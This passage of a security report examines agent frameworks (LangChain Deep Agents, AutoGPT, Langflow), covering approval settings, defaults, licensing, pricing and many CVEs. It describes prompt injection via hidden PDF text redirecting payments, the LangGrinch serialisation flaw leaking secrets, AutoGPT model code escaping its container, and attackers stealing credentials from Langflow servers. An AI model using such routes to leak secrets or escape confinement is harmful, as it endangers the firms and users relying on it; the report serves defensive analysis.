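Subordinate agents can also act without approval. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide to Deep Agents explains that each can have its own approval settings, which override the main agent's. An ordinary subordinate without such settings inherits the main agent's, but one that the developer built separately or that runs on a remote server does not. If a developer moved payments from the main agent to a remote one, the clerk would therefore no longer be asked to approve them unless the developer set up approval again on that server.

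Approval is still useful. Most of these failures happen only if a developer overlooks a warning, and a simple setup that asks for approval of each payment separately avoids nearly all of them. But a developer can add an approval step, test it once and still not have the protection the clerk thinks is there.

### What LangChain leaves to the developer

LangChain's Deep Agents follows what the company calls a "trust the LLM" approach. The agent can do anything its tools allow, and LangChain advises developers to set limits in the tools and the sandbox rather than expect the model to police itself. The name is misleading because developers who follow this advice don't trust the model to avoid prohibited actions.

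In its *Security policy*, LangChain advises developers to assume that a model will use its credentials in every way they permit. If a database login can delete records, developers should plan for the agent deleting them. The company also recommends read-only logins, narrow permissions, containers and several layers of defence, since any one layer can fail.

This is good advice, and it agrees with David C's rule of judging an agent by the tools an attacker could reach through it. It also means that LangChain regards many accidents as the developer's fault. By 2024, LangChain was already asking researchers to read its guidelines on what counts as a security vulnerability and what counts as "developer responsibility" before reporting a flaw. Its bug bounty program generally excludes reports of missing best practices that don't include a working attack.

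Kennedy's draft tried to define more exactly what the project is responsible for. It excluded prompt injection that leads to tool calls, on the grounds that LangChain doesn't control the model, the prompt or the hostile text that a developer exposes the agent to. A reviewer asked why, since such an attack can involve many parts of the software. Kennedy replied that developers can choose any model, so the company cannot guarantee how safely the model behaves.

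A weak point in the draft's argument is that approval is not a default in the Deep Agents library, where the developer has to request it. Kennedy, who wrote the draft with help from Claude Opus 4.6, had limited the project's responsibility to providing approval as "the default security control". The code he cited belongs to the command-line program, a finished coding agent built with the library. Another comment questioned whether even that program had the protections he listed against harmful shell commands.

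### From model-written code to LangGrinch

The first serious flaws in LangChain were in components that ran code written by a model. In early 2023 its calculator component asked a model to turn a sum into Python code and then ran whatever code the model returned, so anyone who could influence the model's reply could run code on the developer's machine. This flaw is listed in the public register as CVE-2023-29374. A component that solved word problems by writing small programs had a similar flaw, listed as CVE-2023-36258.

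In those cases, the component existed to perform the dangerous step. In December 2025, Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security start-up Cyata, found a flaw in code that most developers would never think of as dangerous. The flaw, which Porat named LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664), affected langchain-core, the package on which the company's other libraries depend.

The flaw concerns serialisation, which means turning an object in a program's memory into text that the program can store or send elsewhere. Deserialisation turns the text back into an object. A framework does both constantly. For example, it may serialise a conversation to save it overnight and deserialise it when the clerk returns in the morning.

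The saved text needs some way to distinguish LangChain's own objects from ordinary data, so LangChain gave its objects the label `lc`. When the loading code found a set of values with that label, it rebuilt the LangChain object they described. Ordinary data could contain the same label, by accident or because an attacker had put it there. The saving code should have marked such data as harmless but didn't, so the loading code treated it as one of LangChain's own objects.

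In Cyata's *LangGrinch LangChain Core CVE-2025-68664* (2025), Porat explains why the mistake was hard to spot. He was auditing the code that loads objects, but the error was a missing line in the code that saves them. Earlier researchers had focused on LangChain's tools and its links to other products and reported very little about the core.

An attacker could use a model to produce the dangerous data, so they did not need access to the stored text. A model's reply includes structured fields alongside the words that the user sees, and prompt injection can influence those fields. Several common LangChain features saved and reloaded them automatically, including some that handled logs, live progress updates and message history. Cyata counts 12 affected uses. With the invoice agent, the attack could begin with a line of text in a supplier's PDF and take effect when the framework processed its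 own records.

The main risk was to secrets such as passwords and access keys. Programs often keep these in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. LangChain's format included an object type that represented a secret, and by default the loading code replaced it with the matching environment variable. The attacker might then see the value in the agent's output. The loading code could build only objects on an approved list, but creating some of them could trigger network calls that could send out a secret even if the attacker never saw a reply. Porat found no direct way to run code, though he thought it possible if the application later used a rebuilt object in a particular way.

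LangChain's advice to set limits at the tools would not fully protect against LangGrinch, because an attack did not have to involve a tool call. Without one, the clerk would have had nothing to approve, and a rule against opening the payroll folder would have made no difference. The advice to give an agent narrow credentials is much more useful here, since an attacker can't steal a bank password that the program never had.

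Microsoft's *Case study securing AI application supply chains* (2026) attributes the LangGrinch flaw to a failure to separate data from control signals. David C explains prompt injection the same way, but LangGrinch, like SQL injection, had a complete fix.

### The response to LangGrinch

Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain's maintainers acknowledged it the next day. The official record, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), lists 23 December as the publication date and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The score is high because an attacker needed no account and no action by a user. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of langchain-core contain the fix.

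The maintainers also changed the loading code so that it no longer reads secrets from environment variables by default. This may be the more important change in the long run, because it limits the damage if someone finds another way to pass off data as an object. Porat praised the company for tightening its defaults as well as fixing the error. His report also led to a fix for a closely related flaw in the JavaScript version, CVE-2025-68665.

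On 24 December CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded a proof of concept for LangGrinch (a demonstration that an attack can work) but no real attacks. That was only a day after publication, so the record is little evidence of what happened later. Such attacks would also be hard to notice, because a stolen key still works for its owner and nothing on the clerk's screen changes.

The fix came nineteen days after the report, which is quick, but it protected only those who installed it. Cyata cites download counts of about 98 million for LangChain in the month before publication. Many developers would not have known they had langchain-core, since other packages install it automatically. At the end of January 2026 Microsoft was still urging organisations to check their deployments and upgrade. Some companies earn money from this problem. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) advertises the company's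 scanner for outdated packages next to its description of the flaw, and Cyata ends its account with a pitch for software that finds where a business's agents are running.

LangChain paid Porat $4,000. According to Cyata, this was the largest reward the project's bounty programme had ever given, and earlier ones had been at most $125. LangChain had raised $125 million two months before. Rewards of $125 or less give an independent researcher little reason to spend weeks reading the core library, which may partly explain why so few people had looked there. Porat had another reason to look, because his employer sells security for agents and gains from the publicity.

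One of the 12 uses affected by the flaw was fetching a shared prompt from LangChain Hub, the company's public online prompt library. The Hub delivers prompts in the serialised format, which the loading code then turns into objects. A prompt from a stranger therefore deserves the same caution as a stranger's code, although developers tend to think of prompts as text.

### Who should be responsible for the defaults

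LangChain has a reasonable case for leaving safety settings to developers. It can't know whether an agent will use `write_file` to save a scratch note or overwrite a firm's accounts. If Deep Agents required approval before every edit, an agent working overnight would stop at its first file, and a daytime user would soon approve everything without reading it. Only the developer knows what the agent is for, which credentials it holds and when someone will be available to approve its actions.

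Kennedy explained in the discussion of his draft that a library's severity score should assume the worst way someone might use the library, while a finished program such as the company's coding agent should be secure in most cases. By that standard, a severe flaw in a library may be harmless in most applications that use the library. LangGrinch fits this description, since an application that never reloaded untrusted data was probably not exposed. Cyata advised everyone to upgrade anyway, because few developers could be sure which of the framework's features reloaded such data internally.

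This defence is weakened by the fact that many developers keep the default settings. A developer who builds a first agent in an afternoon probably hasn't read the page that explains why a root folder doesn't confine it. LangChain is not unusual in this respect. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* observes that most agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, now comes with some form of sandboxing, but that users often have to turn it on.

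It helps to compare LangChain's defaults with its own advice. The company can fairly leave a setting to developers when the right choice varies by application, but not when its documentation gives every developer in a given situation the same instruction.

| Situation | Default | LangChain's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a root folder on a real disk | Not confined to it | Always turn confinement on |
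| Several users share a permanent store | Everyone shares the same files | Always divide the store by user or customer |
| The agent runs shell commands on the developer's machine | No approval | Approval strongly recommended |
| Several tool calls need approval at once | Answers matched by order | Match each answer to its call in new agents |

In every row, the library either has the information it needs to choose the safer setting or could require the developer to choose. A developer who names a root folder almost certainly doesn't want the agent to ignore it. A developer who selects the local shell specifies where commands will run, so the library could turn on an approval step by default and still let the developer switch it off for an automated job. None of these changes would require LangChain to know what the agent is for.

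The same test supports LangChain on other settings. No single step limit suits both an invoice check and a week-long research task, and there is no general rule for which of a firm's own tools need a person's consent. A developer who accepts these defaults without thinking bears more of the blame, though a limit of 10,000 steps is hard to defend as a starting point for beginners.

LangChain doesn't charge for any of the safer settings in the table, so it would lose no direct revenue by turning them on by default. The likelier obstacle is that changing a default breaks working programs and annoys the developers whose downloads and goodwill the company depends on. LangChain made such a change within three weeks when a flaw scored 9.3. Without a comparable emergency, it is leaving the change to how approvals are matched until a major release, and in November 2026 an agent with a root folder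 could still read outside it by default.

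## AutoGPT: from an unattended loop to a hosted platform

AutoGPT began as a free program whose maintainers earned nothing when it ran. The company behind it now charges customers for most of the steps their automations take. A common worry is that a vendor that earns money from each run will want agents to do more with less supervision. AutoGPT is a good test of this because its makers built versions with and without the fee.

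### The original loop

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small games and software company called Significant Gravitas, released the first version of AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. In Belcic's description of its cycle, the user typed a goal in ordinary language, and the model, usually GPT-4, split it into smaller tasks and put them in order. The model started on the first task by requesting a tool, such as a web search. The program ran the tool and stored the result, and the model then reviewed its progress, revised the list and chose the next action. AutoGPT wrote its own prompts and so didn't need a person to write each one, as ChatGPT did.

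AutoGPT used the agent loop described in the first section, but it also wrote its own plan and had a longer memory. Its vector database, which finds stored text by similarity of meaning, let it look up something at step fifty that it had read at step three.

By default, a person supervised all of this. According to a beginners' tutorial from ByteXD, the program prompted the user for instructions at every step, and the user could also approve a number of steps at once. "Continuous mode" removed these prompts. AutoGPT's documentation marked this option with a skull, called it "potentially dangerous" and advised against using it, warning that the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

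The project became famous almost at once. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (the project's name was then hyphenated), Xiao (2023) counted 44,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub, in seven days, but judged the program unsuitable for real-world use. In the README, or introductory page, the maintainers called it an experiment that might do poorly at complex business tasks, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results.

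The program often failed because each step depended on the ones before it. According to Belcic, the model typically went wrong by pursuing inessential tasks, misreading data, or inventing a fact and then acting on it. It could also hit the same error repeatedly, and the user paid for each attempt. A model that gets 95% of steps right and never repairs a mistake finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, compared with 90% if it gets 99.5% of steps right. GPT-4 in 2023 was too unreliable for long tasks, and current models are much better, so these failures are a poor guide to how the same loop would perform today.

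Nobody at the project profited from long runs. Auto-GPT's developers asked for sponsors in the README because a full day of development could cost $20 in OpenAI fees, which they called "quite limiting" for a free project. The disclaimer made users responsible for monitoring their OpenAI bills and advised them to set limits. The documentation also warned that an optional self-feedback mode, in which the model compared its actions with its goals, would use more tokens, so even checking the agent's work cost extra.

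### Two ways out of the container

In July 2023 a public vulnerability database listed two flaws in how AutoGPT confined the code its model wrote. The first, OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), affected people who started AutoGPT in a container with a configuration file from the main code folder. The model's code could alter that file and take control of the whole computer the next time AutoGPT started. The second, OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), affected people who ran AutoGPT directly on their machines. AutoGPT put the model's code in a temporary container but did not check the file name the model had chosen, so the model could overwrite Python files outside its workspace.

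Version 0.4.3 fixed both vulnerabilities. OSV rates them 8.1 and 7.5 out of 10, in both cases on the assumption that an attack requires some action by the user. In default mode, unlike continuous mode, users had to approve actions and so had a chance to notice an odd file name, though many beginners could not have judged the code itself.

### A company and a platform of blocks

The company also dates from July 2023, according to OpenUK's *Case study* (2024), a profile by a British body that promotes open technology. By late 2024 it had eight full-time employees and seven part-time contractors. AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* reports that the company hired most of the project's maintainers and raised $12 million in 2023 from investors including Redpoint.

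The company used the money to build a different product. In *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, Richards (2024) announced a visual tool in which users connect blocks that each perform one action, such as reading a file, calling a model, testing a condition or sending an email. Richards promised "specific constraints" that would make the results predictable. The company calls any finished chain of blocks an agent, even one that contains no AI. Under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, most of these chains are workflows, because a person has fixed the order of the steps.

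The platform gives the model much less discretion over the invoice task. In the original program, the model could choose to search the web for the supplier, write a script or skip the comparison with the order. On the platform, a new invoice starts the workflow. One block asks a model to extract the total and order number, and another looks up the order. A condition block compares the two amounts and sends the run either to the payment block or to the email block. If hidden text in the PDF causes the model to report £1,680 instead of £1,840, the amounts match and the firm pays £1,680, which is what it had agreed to pay. The hidden text can't make the workflow skip the comparison, but it can still redirect the money if the person who built the workflow let the payment block take the bank account from the invoice.

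The platform gives the model less freedom than the 2023 program did, but is meant to run with less supervision. By default, a person had to approve every action the old program took. AutoGPT's current documentation advertises cloud assistants that "run indefinitely" and start when triggered.

The company has since let the model make some decisions again. Its platform now includes Otto, a chat assistant that can plan tasks, browse the web, use tools through MCP and build workflows from a description. An "AutoPilot" block similarly appears to let a workflow hand a step over to a model.

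### What the licence allows

At the launch the company split its code between two licences. AutoGPT's README puts the `autogpt_platform` folder under PolyForm Shield and everything else, including the original 2023 agent, under the MIT licence. Anyone may therefore sell that agent as a service. PolyForm Shield is stricter, and its full text is in the public licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, under *PolyForm Shield License 1.0.0*.

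| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Copyright, changes and distribution | Anyone may use, alter and pass on the code for a permitted purpose, if recipients also get the terms |
| Noncompete | Every purpose is permitted except providing a product that competes with the software, or with a product the owner or its affiliates provide using it |
| Competition | A product can compete even if it is free or works through a different kind of interface; one marketed as a practical substitute always competes |
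| New products | If the owner later enters a user's market, the user may keep using earlier versions there but no later ones |
| Discontinued products | Users may compete with a product the owner has dropped, unless the owner reserved that line of business in a notice |
| Sale of business | A buyer of the business can enforce the noncompete rule |
| Patents | A user who claims that the software infringes a patent loses the patent rights granted with it |
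| Violations | After a first written notice, a user has 32 days to comply or lose all rights |
| Liability | The software comes without any warranty |

Under these terms the invoice firm may run the platform on its own server for free and change it as it likes. Richards says a business can probably use AutoGPT behind the scenes of its own online application, such as a tool that writes marketing text. It may not give outsiders direct access to the platform or sell a thin wrapper around it, because the company considers both to be competition.

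PolyForm Shield's noncompete rule means it is not open-source by the usual definition. OpenUK agrees, and ScanCode LicenseDB lists it as source-available. AutoGPT nevertheless labels the self-hosted version "Open source" on its price page. OpenUK describes the business as open core, but the open part is mostly the older software, while the product customers pay for is in the restricted folder. n8n, a rival workflow company, also restricts commercial use through its licence.

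Richards argues that the company could publish more code this way, including the server and marketplace, which businesses typically keep secret. This is a reasonable point, because outsiders can inspect AutoGPT's platform for flaws, which they can't do with the closed-source LangSmith. The licence doesn't forbid studying the code, testing a private copy or publishing the findings. Researchers have evidently done so, since Radical Notion's *significant-gravitas autogpt Vulnerabilities* counted 29 entries for AutoGPT in the public register by June 2026.

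The licence probably discourages outsiders from fixing flaws more than from finding them, because a volunteer who repairs the platform improves a product that only the company may sell as a service. AutoGPT's file history shows that the company also added a contributor licence agreement to the platform's folder on launch day. Such agreements usually give a company broad rights over volunteers' work.

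The licence restricts forks, which are separate copies that other people develop, more strictly. A user can patch a private copy, but a group that offered a safer AutoGPT as a substitute would break the licence even if it charged nothing. Developers can ordinarily take over a badly maintained open-source project, but here they would have to wait until the company stopped offering the product, and even then a notice in the code could prevent them.

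The new-products clause could leave some businesses without security fixes. Suppose the invoice firm builds an invoice-checking service on the platform and sells it to other firms. If AutoGPT later launches a similar service, the firm can keep selling its own, but only on versions published before the launch. If someone later finds a serious flaw, the firm can't install the official fix for that service. It would have to repair the old version itself or negotiate a separate licence, which Richards invites companies to discuss.

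### Plans and charges

AutoGPT's *Choose the plan that's right for you* lists two plans. Pro costs $50 a month. Max costs $320 and includes priority support and 8.5 times as much use of the chat assistant. A Team plan with administrator roles is "coming soon", so small firms currently lack those controls, as they do on LangSmith's cheaper plans.

The subscription covers chat with Otto and with "Experts", which the company presents as members of an AI team. Customers pay for workflow runs separately, from a prepaid wallet of credits, on the same terms on both plans. AutoGPT's *Credits & Billing* explains that the platform deducts credits as each block runs. Some blocks have a fixed price. The price of others depends on tokens, running time, the amount of data or an outside provider's charges, so the platform may estimate it beforehand and correct it afterwards, which can push the wallet's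 balance below zero. If the wallet is empty, paid blocks can't start and scheduled tasks may fail.

The price of a run varies. If an invoice run cost three cents in credits, the firm's 30,000 invoices would add $900 a month to its $50 subscription.

A firm that hosts the platform on its own server pays AutoGPT nothing, but it pays for the server and for an account with a model company. It also relies partly on that company to limit its spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which only notify the customer, from a hard limit, which interrupts traffic. A firm that sets only an alert could still run up a large bill.

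The price page lists the same main safety controls for Pro, Max and self-hosted users: human approvals, budget caps for each task and a stop function.

### Flaws in the platform

The 2023 flaws mostly endangered the user's own computer, but several newer ones endanger a server that many people share. The worst involved a developers' tool that could write new code onto the server and run it. The company had marked this tool as disabled, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24780* (2026), the platform did not check for this when a user ran the tool directly. Any logged-in user could therefore run code on the server. On a default self-hosted installation with sign-up enabled, a stranger could create an account and do the same.

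The company's fix in version 0.6.44 was incomplete. Two weeks after the first entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-26020* (2026) described another way to reach the same tool, by placing it inside a workflow. This flaw scored 9.4, and version 0.6.48 fixed it. Removing the tool from working installations would have prevented both flaws.

Other flaws came from missing limits. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-32422 (GCVE-0-2025-32422)* (2026) describes a block that loops through a list with no limit on repetitions, so a user could make it download files until the server's disk was full. Eight of the 12 flaws listed in vuln.today's *Autogpt* (mid-2026) let someone exhaust memory or disk space. The old warning that AutoGPT might run forever was about a model failing to stop, but a fixed workflow can also run forever without any model.

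One flaw let users bypass a billing limit. Normally, a workflow's paid blocks stop when the user runs out of credits. *CVE-2026-45023 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), explains that users who called blocks directly from another program bypassed the credit check and could run any number of them for free. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45023* (2026) dates the entry to 28 May and rates the flaw medium severity. AutoGPT had an obvious financial reason to fix the flaw, and did so in version 0.6.59.

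In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72922* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported that an outsider could bypass the secret protecting certain workflows and start them with the owner's authority. If the invoice firm's payment workflow had been one of these, a stranger could have submitted an invoice to it, and the firm would presumably have paid for the run as well. Version 0.6.70 fixes the flaw.

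Radical Notion found that none of the 29 entries was in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. But it found public demonstrations of an attack for 20 of them, so anyone who hosts the platform and falls behind on updates is taking a considerable risk.

### Do usage fees reward autonomy?

AutoGPT earns more when customers' workflows run more often. A report that costs three cents per run costs $21.60 a month if it runs hourly and 90 cents if it runs daily. Scheduled runs can easily outnumber manual ones, and a workflow uses no paid blocks while it waits for approval. LangSmith's trace fees also rise with the number of runs. AutoGPT's ambitions fit this incentive, since OpenUK reports that the company wants hundreds of specialised agents to work together without human intervention.

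But the opposite happened with AutoGPT. The maintainers built continuous mode when they earned nothing from long runs and paid OpenAI for their own. Once they had a product to sell, they gave the model less freedom because businesses wanted predictable results. This is only one case, and it probably had a lot to do with how weak the models were in 2023 and 2024.

The current prices also give AutoGPT different incentives in different parts of the product. Otto has more discretion than an ordinary workflow, but customers pay for it through a subscription with a usage allowance. Within that allowance, every extra step Otto takes costs AutoGPT money and earns it nothing, so the company has a reason to keep Otto's work short. The fees that rise with use come mainly from workflows, where the model usually has little choice about the next step. AutoPilot blocks may be an exception, if the company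 charges for them by use.

Fear of losing a customer is a strong restraint on AutoGPT when the customer is large. The invoice firm would pay AutoGPT $11,400 a year. If a fault doubled the firm's runs for a week, AutoGPT would take an extra $210, some of which would go to the model company, so it would be foolish to risk the account for that. The restraint is weaker when a hobbyist pays $21.60 for an hourly report that nobody reads, because neither side has much reason to investigate.

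The company has added usage controls that reduce its own income. The release notes for *AutoGPT Platform v0.5.0* list a cost display and a stop button for runs among the new features of March 2025, about six months after the launch. Customers can now also set a spending cap for each Expert.

Refunds are a weaker protection. In January 2026, AutoGPT's terms of use made users solely responsible for their costs and did not mention refunds. They also limited the platform to personal, non-commercial use, although Richards had launched it for businesses. One clause seems to apply the terms only to material the company provides free of charge, so paying customers may have a separate agreement.

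The fee therefore encourages frequent, unattended runs more than giving the model more freedom. Most of the resulting harm is wasted money, and the customer's balance limits that loss unless automatic refills are on. AutoGPT could require customers to set a spending cap before turning on refills, and would lose little income except from runs that nobody wanted. But like a step limit, a cap on credits would do little to prevent a single bad payment.

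## Langflow: a free visual builder, its owner IBM and its unsafe defaults

Langflow is a free, open-source program for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. IBM owns the company that created it. IBM earns no fee when someone runs Langflow on their own server, so it gains mainly if many developers adopt the program and some later buy other IBM products. This gives IBM a strong reason to make Langflow easy to start using. Until October 2026, a newly installed Langflow server automatically logged in every visitor with full rights. Attackers have exploited at least 13 flaws in the program, so it is a good test of the claim that the need for easy adoption produces unsafe defaults.

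### Why Langflow runs its users' code

A Langflow user drags components onto a canvas and joins them with lines to make a "flow". One component might read a PDF, another call a model, and a third search a database. The invoice firm could build its agent this way in an afternoon.

Langflow's components resemble AutoGPT's blocks, but each one is Python code that users can open and rewrite, and users can also add their own. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* lists custom components among Langflow's features, along with an assistant that writes components on request.

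The server has to execute this code because running a flow means running its components. But Langflow could have limited what the code can access by running it in a sandbox, as LangSmith does with code that agents write. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) reports that Langflow by design does not support sandboxing. Any logged-in user can therefore run code on the server, which Sunkavally, a researcher at the security company Horizon3.ai, calls "remote code execution as a feature". The same ability was a critical flaw on AutoGPT's platform.

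This makes the login far more important than in most web applications. An intruder who gets into an ordinary account on an accounting website can usually see only that account's records, but on a Langflow server they can read any file or password the program can read.

Operators can restrict custom components, but the restriction is hard to enforce because so many parts of Langflow run code. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* describes one component that lacked a check the developers had applied to others. A logged-in user could run code through that component even after the operator had turned custom components off.

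### From start-up to IBM

DataStax, a database company, bought the start-up behind Langflow in 2024, and IBM bought DataStax in early 2025, according to The Stack. The start-up, also called Langflow, was the project's main maintainer.

According to The Stack, developers commonly use Langflow to connect a model to a vector database so that the model can answer questions using a company's private documents. DataStax was probably interested in Langflow because anyone who builds such a flow needs a database, and DataStax sold one. IBM may have a similar aim, since its security bulletins list Langflow under its data-platform business. IBM also sells models, servers and consulting, which a company might want after trying out an agent in Langflow.

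When a larger company buys a framework, it pays the programmers and can recover the cost through its other products. Free users can benefit, because the owner has less need to reserve useful features for a paid edition. Langflow's release notes for version 1.13 list tools for managing teams and roles, whereas LangSmith offers role-based access only to Enterprise customers. This version of Langflow can also log who changed which flow, though the operator has to turn logging on.

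A large owner can also afford a security team, but Langflow's maintainers were still hard to reach in February 2025, when Horizon3 found a critical flaw. Horizon3 filed a private report on GitHub, posted a public request for someone to read it, tried DataStax's bug-reporting service and finally sent an email. DataStax acknowledged the report four days after the first attempt. The maintainers finished a fix on 5 March but did not release it until 31 March.

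Almost a year later, with IBM in charge, the security company Tenable had more trouble contacting the maintainers. It tried three times in January and February 2026, then published its findings on 27 March, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Stack reports that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix the flaw. The fix itself probably took about three months, because The Stack says the flaw was fixed in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates to 14 April.

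IBM's handling of flaws became more visible in the second half of 2026. IBM now receives reports of flaws and publishes bulletins with severity scores and affected versions. It published records for 29 Langflow flaws on 29 October, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Operators are better off knowing about the flaws, even though the number looks alarming.

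### Automatic login

Langflow added a login system in version 0.5 and set it to log users in automatically by default, according to Langflow's *Sign Up and Sign In*. With this setting on, the program gave each visitor a superuser session, which can read and change everything, without asking for a password. This is convenient for trying Langflow on a laptop that nobody else can reach, but on a public server, anyone who finds the address gets the same rights and, because Langflow users can run code, effectively controls the server.

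In version 1.12.8, the setting was on by default, even though the developers warned in its description in the code that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments".

According to Langflow's documentation, version 1.9 required authentication for requests from other programs even when automatic login was on. This offered little protection, because the server gave the necessary credentials to anyone who asked. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) explains that a caller could get a superuser token, which works like a temporary password, and use it for 365 days. Langflow also had loose rules about which websites could communicate with the server, so a malicious website could potentially steal a token through a visitor's browser.

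Turning off automatic login did not always secure a Langflow server. Horizon3's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* describes a superuser account that Langflow created with the same name and password on every default installation. Langflow was supposed to remove this account when an operator turned off automatic login, but it did not do so if anyone had already used automatic login. An operator who tried Langflow first and secured it later could leave the server open to anyone who knew the standard password. The flaw affected version 1.10.1 and earlier, and Langflow's notes for the 1.10 series record the removal of the shared password.

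Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, turned automatic login off by default. Langflow lists this as a breaking change because people who rely on automatic login may lock themselves out if they don't set up a password before upgrading. According to The Hacker News, Langflow's documentation warns that anyone who reinstalls the program to get back in could permanently lose their flows.

### Eighteen months of attacks

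By 30 October 2026, CISA had listed six Langflow flaws in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The security company VulnCheck keeps a similar list, which usually records attacks earlier. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, gives the dates from both lists.

| Flaw | Problem | On VulnCheck's list | On CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Strangers could run code without logging in | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
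| CVE-2026-33017 | A feature for public flows ran strangers' code | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | The server did not properly check where requests came from | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Users could get around access limits | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | The server accepted functions from an untrusted source | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
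| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login let strangers run code | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

CISA listed two of these flaws about four and five months after VulnCheck did. An organisation that waited for CISA before updating would have left its servers open to attack for those months. VulnCheck also lists six exploited Langflow flaws that CISA does not. It detected attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768, on 30 August, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026).

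CVE-2025-3248 was the flaw that Horizon3 had struggled to report. Langflow has a feature that checks whether a component's code is valid. Python can execute parts of a function as soon as it reads the function's definition, so the check could run the code it was inspecting. Langflow also let people use this feature without logging in. Sunkavally noticed the problem within minutes of opening the source code. The official record from MITRE (2025) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

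The flaw's public record came out on 7 April 2025, a week after the fix. Someone published a working attack two days later, and VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited three days after that. Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes one campaign that used published attack code. The attackers examined each server and installed Flodrix, malware that adds a computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can overwhelm websites with traffic. Trend Micro thinks the attackers were probably also looking for valuable servers to attack again later.

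Langflow's fix required a login before anyone could use the code check. But on a server with automatic login, an attacker could get a superuser token and then use the same code check. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes this combination as CVE-2026-9198 and lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. Default installations therefore stayed open to much the same attack for about 15 months after the first fix. IBM announced the repair, version 1.10.1, on 2 July 2026.

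CVE-2026-33017 gave attackers another way to run code on the server. Langflow lets people publish a flow, such as a chatbot, for visitors without an account. When a visitor starts a public flow, the server should run the version stored in its database. OSV's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) explains that the server also accepted a replacement flow from the visitor and executed any code in it.

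The project published its advisory on 17 March 2026. The public record based on that advisory lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version but also links to release 1.8.2 as a fix. If only 1.9.0 was safe, users had no complete fix for four weeks after the details became public.

IBM did better in one respect in October by releasing version 1.13.0 six days before announcing two more critical flaws, both rated 9.8. One let attackers bypass authentication, and the other let them run code through the feature that lists a server's tools over MCP. By 2 November CISA had not listed either, though a public security-testing toolkit already contained a module that used the first flaw to list a server's tools without logging in.

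The October fix was still hard to install. Version 1.12.8, released the same day as 1.13.0, still had both flaws, so users could not get the security fix without the other changes in 1.13.0. That version changes how people sign in and removes several components, such as the one for a local Chroma database. If the invoice firm kept its supplier records in that database, it would have to move them and change its flow before it could safely upgrade.

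### What attackers took

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys within hours of the March advisory. It spread them across several cloud providers and regions and recorded attacks on them for the first 48 hours. The first attack came about 20 hours after the advisory was published, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). No attack code was public, so the attackers had apparently built their own from the advisory.

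Six internet addresses attacked the decoys, but there may have been only two attackers. Four of the addresses sent identical test requests within 35 minutes of the first attack, and Sysdig attributes those requests to a single operator using several machines. The other two sent stolen data to the same server.

The second group went well beyond testing. Within about 25 hours of the advisory, one attacker was copying environment variables, which on a typical Langflow server include database passwords and keys to cloud accounts. The attacker also searched for database files and copied settings files that held secrets.

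If the invoice firm had been running one of these servers, the attacker could have used the firm's model-company key to run up a bill. A stolen bank login would be much worse, because the attacker could try to make payments directly, bypassing any approval step in the agent. As with LangGrinch, credentials with narrow permissions would be the better protection.

VulnCheck ran decoys for longer and saw what attackers did after they got in. It put one online on 12 May 2026 with automatic login enabled, and an intruder had control of it by 20 May. The intruder used the file-upload flaw Tenable had found, added tools for remote access and ran a program to collect passwords. On another decoy, an attacker used CVE-2025-3248 more than a year after it was fixed. This attacker mined cryptocurrency, turned off the server's security log and searched for other machines to attack.

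Reiter and colleagues count more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws on VulnCheck's decoys. This count is a poor measure of the number of real victims, because the company deliberately left the decoys vulnerable and one attacker can make many attempts. Both companies also sell products that help customers respond to such attacks. Their observations are still good evidence that attackers want the passwords and computing power on Langflow servers.

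Another flaw, which the project disclosed in March 2026, let strangers read the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users, saw no attempts to exploit it until 19 August, then recorded 275 IP addresses trying by the end of the month. It could not confirm that any succeeded. An attacker who had stolen the key could still forge logins after the operator updated Langflow, so CrowdSec told operators to replace the key as well.

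The number of exposed servers seems to have grown quickly. Sunkavally cites a count of more than 500 in April 2025 from Censys, a company that scans the internet. By June 2026 The Stack had cited a Censys count of 7,000. VulnCheck later found only hundreds that were both active and vulnerable. Most of the 7,000 may not have had the flaws VulnCheck checked for, or the two companies may have counted differently.

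### How much easy setup explains

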